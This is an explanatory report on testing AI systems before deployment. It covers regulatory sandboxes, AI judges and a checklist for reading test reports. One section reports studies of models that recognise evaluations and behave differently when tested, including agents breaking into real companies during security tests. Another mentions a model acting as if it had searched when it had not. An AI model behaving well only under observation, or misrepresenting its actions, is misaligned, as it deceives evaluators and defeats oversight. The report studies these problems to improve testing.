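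The MHRA concludes that companies can prepare for attacks that seldom happen and miss the variety of ordinary use. This supports testing in both settings but does little to justify removing the filter, because ordinary consultations do not test how well it would stop deliberate misuse.

With both safeguards on, 20% of real notes had risky content, but only 1.3% of the passages in an average note did. A buyer who saw only the second figure might think the problem was minor. Both figures depend on an AI model's judgement of what counted as risky. In the virtual tests, for example, the model flagged an invented line telling the patient to seek help if symptoms got worse.

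### Explanations, monitoring and updates

OncoFlow's developers expected simple rule-based software to be easier to explain and language models to be more accurate, but the rule-based software did so badly that there was hardly a trade-off to measure. In their survey of 16 clinicians, 75% called it "extremely important" to understand the AI's reasoning. Most wanted either a full breakdown or step-by-step reasoning, and only 19% were satisfied with a short summary.

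The MHRA concluded that it could usefully set out what makes a good explanation for different audiences. The survey measured what clinicians wanted, but not whether explanations make them safer. Testers could test this by giving doctors some wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, and counting how many they reject, since a persuasive explanation might lead doctors to accept more of them.

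FAMOS, from the company Newton's Tree, tracks the quality of the data going into an AI system, the system's outputs and how often staff agree with them. Newton's Tree tried it with chest X-ray software at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. Over time, readers in Glasgow agreed with the AI more often, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable.

The MHRA's summary describes this as "a pattern of over-reliance", but the case study cautions that the analysis was unfinished and that a single reader could have caused the trend. The four Glasgow readers were all trainees, and some of their sessions were at night. Three of the four in Leeds had more than ten years' experience, and they all worked in office hours. The comparison cannot show whether experience, tiredness or something else made the difference. Readers may also agree with the software more often because they have learned that it is usually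 right. A better measure of over-reliance would be how often they accept its mistakes.

NHS England used Safe Summarisation to test a predetermined change control plan, in which a company and its assessor agree in advance which updates the company may make without a new assessment. NHS England replaced the product's language model with a newer one. Summaries became more complete and more concise but harder to read. The test criteria required that no measure get significantly worse, so the update failed on readability. NHS England presented the drop as evidence that its monitoring worked and that people have to interpret such changes. Both points are reasonable, but the update still failed the test. If a small loss of readability is acceptable, the plan should set the limit before the update.

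On thresholds in general, the MHRA notes that a change can be statistically significant without mattering to patients. It recommends guidance on these plans and wants companies to design monitoring before launch. It also warns that human oversight may weaken as staff get used to a reliable product.

### Singapore's pairs of users and testers

The AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications covered ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve of the applications were for internal users and five were for external users.

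Almost all the applications were already in use, so the pilot is only indirect evidence about testing before deployment. But the testers could examine complete products, including their links to company databases. They would have learned little about these products from a language model's benchmark scores.

Participants found it surprisingly hard to decide what to test. Most cared about accuracy and robustness, rules specific to their use, and harmful content. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications open to outsiders.

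No participant had suitable test data ready. The testers usually built datasets for each use, and many added deliberate attacks or simulated unusual cases. The AI Verify Foundation recommends using both people and AI to create such data. It also advises testers to examine the steps between input and output. For example, if a hospital assistant gives a wrong answer, testers should check whether it found the wrong guideline or misread the right one, because the two faults need different fixes.

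The foundation's summary gives the number of applications and methods but no error rates. The testing firms also had a commercial interest in the finding that companies need expert testers, though the Airlock's experience supports that finding. Some participants chose their own partners, so the pairing did not guarantee that the testers were independent.

After the pilot, the AI Verify Foundation and its parent authority consulted on a voluntary starter kit for testing. The kit covers hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack, according to the foundation's *What's next?*. The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, continues to bring users and testers together.

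### AI models as judges

Human review and AI judges (language models that score another model's output) were the two most popular ways of assessing results in Singapore. The AI Verify Foundation considers AI judges necessary because people cannot read thousands of outputs, but says that human experts have to calibrate them. The Airlock's figures show why this calibration is needed.

Philips had an AI judge score summaries of radiology reports. Two radiologists then reviewed its scores for 70 summaries, giving 140 verdicts on each quality:

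| Quality | Radiologists agreed with the judge |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 84% |
| Basis in the report's findings | 78% |
| Accuracy | 75% |
| Completeness | 65% |

These figures may overstate how closely the judge matches the radiologists, because the radiologists saw its scores when deciding whether they agreed. When they gave their own scores, their agreement with the judge was only fair to good. The judge tended to give high marks, and it scored summaries with recommendations higher even when the recommendations were inappropriate, such as a recommendation for surgery in a radiologist's summary.

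Philips also planted errors in the reports, for example by swapping left and right, to test whether the judge would detect them. This was the most useful part of the design, but the MHRA does not give the share that the judge detected. A hospital would need that figure before relying on a judge to find dangerous mistakes.

The MHRA reports that NHS England found two further weaknesses. When NHS England summarised and scored the same notes 500 times, the scores for completeness varied widely. It then simulated the arrival of a new disease halfway through a four-week period. Neither the summarising model nor the judging model had information about the disease, and the scores did not change. They fell only after the testers removed symptoms and other context from the notes. The unchanged scores could mean either that the first summaries were good or that both models missed the same thing.

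NHS England therefore also worked with clinicians on 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A model answers each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary, and software compares the answers. The method still relies on AI, but clinicians decide which facts matter.

Human experts can be an imperfect standard too. In an Airlock workshop, the makers of Octopath, which analyses tissue samples for cancer, described a model that found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists. A chemical stain suggested that many of the extra cells were in fact dividing. A test scored against the pathologists' count would have marked those detections as errors. The figures were an example for discussion, but the problem could affect any AI system that outperforms the people who label its test data.

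### Norwegian guidance and live testing in British finance

Norway's data protection authority opened its AI sandbox in 2020 and publishes a report on each project. The sandbox offers guidance rather than a technical platform. One project concerned an AI system at Akershus University Hospital that predicts heart failure from ECGs. The authority and the hospital discussed how the system might work less well for some groups of patients, and how the hospital could detect this. Such advice can improve a later test, but it does not show how much the system's performance differs between groups.

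Another project, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, looked at Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and documents. One legal concern was that Copilot can use any file the user can open, including files the user should never have had access to. A university could test for this by placing marked documents in badly protected folders and counting how many Copilot reveals.

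The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced AI Live Testing in 2025, in which firms try out AI in real markets with the regulator's support. The first group of firms included the banks Monzo, NatWest and Santander, and the FCA brought in Advai, a specialist testing company. Such a test could show whether customers understand a chatbot's explanation of a refused loan, but it works less well for harms that take a long time to appear. Bad pension advice, for example, may not cost a customer anything until long after the trial.

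### What investment figures leave out

The FCA also runs the financial technology sandbox that opened in 2016, which researchers have studied more closely than any AI sandbox. In 2020 Giulio Cornelli and colleagues reported that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it, compared with firms that did not enter. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The researchers suggested that the sandbox gave investors more information about the firms and reduced uncertainty about regulation.

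In its own 2017 review, the FCA reported that about 90% of firms that had completed tests in the first group were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after their tests.

These results matter to a start-up looking for money, but they are weak evidence about safety. Investors pay for expected profits, and a lender can be profitable even if its software wrongly rejects many good applicants. If a sandbox test revealed a dangerous fault and the company gave up the product, the public would be safer, but this would count as a failure in the survival statistics.

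Selecting stronger applicants also makes sandboxes look more effective than they are. Suppose 100 firms apply, half of them strong and half weak. Without help, 80% of the strong firms and 40% of the weak ones would survive for three years. If the regulator admits 30 strong firms and the sandbox has no effect, 80% of them survive, compared with about 51% of the 70 rejected firms. The sandbox would still seem to have raised survival by 29 percentage points.

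Cornelli and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing similar firms and using the fact that groups entered at different times. They could not remove it entirely, because a regulator may choose firms for qualities that do not appear in the data, such as a careful management team. The FCA's 90% figure has a further bias because it excludes firms that dropped out before completing their tests. The FCA accepted 50 of 146 applications to the first two groups, and 41 firms went on to test.

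An authority with more suitable applicants than places could choose among the applicants by lot. Researchers could then fairly compare those admitted with those turned away, and they should count errors, complaints and injuries after launch as well as investment.

The AI Airlock has the same selection problem. The MHRA favoured companies that already had access to data and a place to test. The University of Nottingham, which evaluated the pilot, found that the chosen companies were already well prepared. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how an average medical start-up would do.

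### Where technical findings were published

The same selection helps explain why the Airlock has test results to publish and Germany's simulated sandbox, whose companies had no usable data, does not. Organisers who want measurements from a sandbox probably have to either choose companies that can produce them or provide the data themselves.

The most informative tests addressed a narrow question and included a comparison. AutoMedica compared two systems on the same kind of question, and TORTUS AI switched each safeguard on and off. Spain's checklists cover more of the law but do not require anyone to count a product's errors.

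Experts were important in both the British and the Singaporean tests. Clinicians wrote questions, reviewed answers and noticed when a score made no sense. In Singapore, the organisers found experts essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

The MHRA also made it easier for companies to publish imperfect results. Philips' case study begins with a notice that the findings do not imply any fault in the product. EU authorities could offer similar wording to participants who hesitate to release an exit report.

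Lack of time limited the tests. Philips did not assess the clinical accuracy of its summaries, and NHS England did not complete its test of over-reliance. Companies had about six months in the second phase, but the Airlock's technical experts thought six to twelve months of testing would be more appropriate. The third phase has £3.6 million over three years, according to the MHRA, and its current round focuses on oversight after release. A separate Airlock for AI in mental health opened on 23 November 2026, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock*.

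## Judging what a passed test is worth

Suppose a hospital is considering buying the X-ray tool for collapsed lungs, and the provider sends a test report showing a pass in all four scenarios. The hospital did not choose the tests, watch them or see the images. A notified body that reads the report later is in much the same position. A sandbox exit report does not settle the matter, since it is not a permission to sell. Even an honestly reported pass can poorly predict how the tool will perform on the hospital's own patients, but a careful reader can often find out why.

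### Tests that the provider chose

The provider has the most to gain from a pass, and it usually influences which tests the system has to take. Buscemi and colleagues call this an evident conflict of interest and point out that a provider can make an assessment look favourable by leaving things out, without misreporting anything. The X-ray tool imagined earlier found 70% of collapsed lungs in patients lying down and 97% in everyone else. A provider that left out the patients lying down could truthfully report 97%.

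The reader can spot omissions by comparing the list of tests with the instructions for use and the risk management file. If the instructions allow portable X-rays but none of the test images came from a portable machine, the tests don't cover a permitted use. The reader should also ask for every test that the provider planned or started, including any it abandoned. Buscemi and colleagues leave open whether the provider, the tester or the authority should make the final selection.

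An experiment outside AI suggests that test results depend heavily on who picks and pays the tester. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In 2013 Esther Duflo and colleagues reported that these auditors had found 7% of plants above the limit for particulates, while 59% were above it when measured again independently. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat part of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report a plant as compliant. A sandbox authority could copy most of this by choosing the laboratory itself. A hospital can at least repeat some of the measurements by running a few hundred of its own past X-rays through the tool.

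### Familiar cases and changed systems

A system can also pass because its training data included patients from the test. Suppose a tool is tested on 200 patients with collapsed lungs, 80 of whom also appeared in its training data, and it correctly identifies all 80. It then needs to identify only 100 of the other 120, or 83%, to reach a pass mark of 90%. This overlap can occur by accident when one patient has several X-rays and the developers divide the collection by image instead of by patient.

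A much higher score on old or public cases than on new ones is the usual sign that a system saw the test cases in training. For a medical system, the remedy is to test on patients treated after the last training date, preferably at a hospital that supplied no training data. Developers train language models on so much of the internet that any published test may be in the training data, which can distort the result even if it doesn't include the answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites research suggesting that knowledge about tests acquired in training may make a model behave more safely in them, even if it never mentions being tested.

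The product on sale may also differ from the system that the testers had. A version number can reveal an update, but a difference in safeguards is easier to miss. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had to choose between measuring the model alone and measuring it with its safeguards, which refused some requests or let an older model answer them. One evaluator, Artificial Analysis, found that the older model was used in roughly 8% of its tasks. A developer comparing models may prefer the result without safeguards, but a hospital needs the result for the product its staff will use.

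The test report should identify the software version, the cut-off, the safeguards and any other model that may answer. After each change, the provider can rerun a fixed set of sealed cases and send the buyer the result. The buyer should write this retesting into the contract, because a provider that runs the software on its own servers can change it overnight without anyone at the hospital noticing.

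### The sepsis model, before and after launch

An AI system that does well at its test site can do poorly at a site with different conditions. The best-documented example is a sepsis model from Epic, an American maker of hospital record software. As described earlier, the first version did far worse at the University of Michigan than Epic had reported. Across several outside tests, its scores ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

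Epic released a second version in 2022, which a health system can tune on its own past patients. Epic's tests at three sites gave scores of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it in live use at four health systems, over 227,091 hospital visits:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
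|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in live use (0.5 is chance) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's own tests predicted live performance well this time, as measured by the overall score. But to treat patients, a hospital has to choose a cut-off, and the right one varied from 14 to 37 across hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer.

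The last row matters even more. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 60% of the remaining cases is only about 42% of all cases. Wong and colleagues disclose the exclusion, but someone who read only the sensitivity would expect the model to catch far more patients than it does.

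They also suspect that the first version did badly outside Epic's tests partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that uses those orders can score well without telling the doctor anything new. Testers can check for this by counting only the predictions made before the staff first acted. The second version's scores fell only slightly under this check, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

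All four health systems had tuned the model on their own records before launch, so the study can't show how it would perform without tuning. A buyer should be wary of any report that doesn't describe the patients, the equipment and the share of patients who were ill. The best remedy is to run the model in shadow mode on the hospital's own patients for a few weeks, which also gives staff the data to set the cut-off. They should also check the number of alerts, because staff at the four systems would have faced 21 to 35 for each case of sepsis that the model caught within the next 12 hours.

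### Users who leave things out

Testers tend to give a system complete, well-organized information, which real users often don't. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what might be wrong in ten medical scenarios and how urgently the patient needed help. When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to three language models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People who used a search engine or their other usual sources did better than those who consulted the models.

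Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. In others, the model suggested the right condition and the user ignored it. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may well generate better questions. But the usual tests would not have revealed the problem in any model. Scores on medical exam questions had almost no relation to how well people did, and patients simulated by language models did better than real people. If a report describes "user testing", the buyer should therefore find out who the users were. Simulated patients and the provider's own engineers are no substitute for the people who will use the tool. For the X-ray tool,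 the test users should include junior doctors on a night shift.

### Models that recognise a test

A product can also behave well only because it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and clean their exhaust only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. This problem matters for AI agents and for assistants that read and write text, but it hardly arises for an X-ray classifier, which receives only an image.

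Today's models are good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. On the same scale as the sepsis model, they scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. In a study of 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), recognition depended more on whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions than on its size, so a buyer can't assume that a small model won't recognise a test.

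The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test act differently in it. In 2025, Anthropic's alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signal for being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), however, cites research on 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they seemed to be observed. A model may also behave worse in a test because it believes that nothing in the simulation is real, which is one explanation for the agents that broke into real companies during security tests.

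The plainest sign that a model recognizes a test is that it mentions the test in its written reasoning. Beam's developer compares how often the model does this in safety tests and in real use (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). A large gap suggests that the tests look artificial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

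A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't recognized the test. Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal that separated tests from ordinary conversations in all six open models they examined, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no hint of it. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that developers measure test recognition directly and publish the results alongside the safety results.

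Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognize by building it from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off before an answer, and had the new model write that answer. A model asked to sort the results classified about 5% of these conversations as tests, the same share as for real traffic. It classified 99% or more of ordinary tests as tests, often because of details such as exam-style questions.

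The UK's AI Security Institute describes a limit to this remedy in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Nobody yet gives certain dangerous tasks to an AI, so a model given one could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details. Controlling a real power grid is probably one such task. The operator would have to rely on limited permissions and close monitoring, because no test result could justify trusting the system on its own.

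### Forecasts checked after release

The OpenAI method also produced numerical forecasts that the researchers checked against real outcomes, which is rare. For GPT-5.4, they estimated how often the model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then measured the same rates in real conversations after release. Forecasts for this and two earlier models were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Where the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. A standard set of difficult prompts did so in seven, about what chance would produce.

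The worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues expected this in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers and found it in 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real product. If the two had matched, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Overall, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor worked about as well as the forecasts, because many of the rates had barely changed. A forecast is most useful to a buyer when a new version behaves differently from the old one.

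Driverless cars allow a higher-stakes comparison between test results and later performance. In 2021 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's driverless car in place of the human drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The road results matched the simulation in direction and roughly in size, though the two studies count different things and Waymo carried out both.

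Many safety-critical systems have figures from before and after launch but no forecast to compare them with. On the I-24 motorway in Tennessee, an AI system has adjusted the speed limit since 2023. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit Control System* reports that secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, fell from 7.2 a month to 3.6, although traffic grew by 6.6%. When the system was not lowering the limit, crashes of all kinds rose from 23.6 a month to 26.5. These results are encouraging, though other changes on the road may have helped. But without a prediction from before the launch, nobody can use them to judge whether the tests were any good.

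### False assurance or a baseline

Critics of testing before deployment argue that a pass makes people less careful. The sepsis model's history supports this view. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the first version, and hospitals often install such tools without checking them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues. In August 2025, years after outsiders had published poor results, more than 100 organisations were still using it. A certificate or an official-looking exit report could easily make people less careful in the same way. Ahern also notes that there is little empirical research on whether regulatory sandboxes work.

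Defenders reply that testing finds faults while they are still easy to fix. Several of the products described earlier had better safeguards after their time in a sandbox, and in each case the alternative was to let customers find the fault.

Testing also gives the people who later monitor the system a baseline. Suppose the X-ray tool found 92% of collapsed lungs in its tests, and a hospital then sees 50 patients with a collapsed lung in three months. Staff should expect the tool to miss about four. If it misses ten, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time, something has changed, and they can suspend the tool while they look for the cause. To make this comparison, the hospital has to find out about the misses, for example by checking the tool's flags against the radiologists' final reports.

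The critics seem right about what people do with a pass, but this is a reason to change what a pass permits. It should allow use only under the conditions of the test, and only as long as someone keeps comparing the results in use with the test report. If nobody will do that, the test may well do more harm than good, because it removes the doubt that would have kept people watching.

### Questions to ask of a report

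Some of the answers below should stop deployment until the danger is gone. Others should mean returning the system to the provider for repairs or more tests, or restricting its use to the conditions in which the evidence holds. If several of these measures apply, the strictest takes precedence.

| Question | Worrying answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system fail any scenario that could kill or seriously injure someone? | Yes, and no new test followed the repair | Stop |
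| Can staff notice a failure and step in before it does harm? | No, or nobody tested it | Stop |
| Who will compare results in use with the test? | Nobody | Stop until someone has the job |
| What did the tests leave out? | A serious risk from the provider's own risk file | Send back |
| When did the provider set the pass marks? | After seeing results, or it can't prove when | Send back |
| How many independent cases were there, and how many failures? | Only percentages, or too few cases for the pass mark | Send back |
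| Could the system have met the cases in training? | The provider can't rule it out | Send back for tests on new cases |
| Is the tested version the one on sale, with the same settings and safeguards? | No | Send back for a rerun |
| Do the test site's patients, equipment and conditions match ours? | Only some of them | Restrict to those that match |
| Did people like our own users take part? | No, only experts or simulated users | Restrict to a supervised trial |
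| Could the model tell that it was in a test? | Yes, or nobody checked | Restrict its permissions and monitor it |

A buyer will rarely get a perfect set of answers. Suppose the X-ray tool's report covers 200 collapsed lungs per scenario, with dated pass marks and junior doctors among the readers, though no images from the hospital's make of scanner. The hospital has no reason to reject the tool, but it should first run it in shadow mode on its own scanner and show doctors the flags only once it has enough cases of collapsed lung to check the sensitivity.
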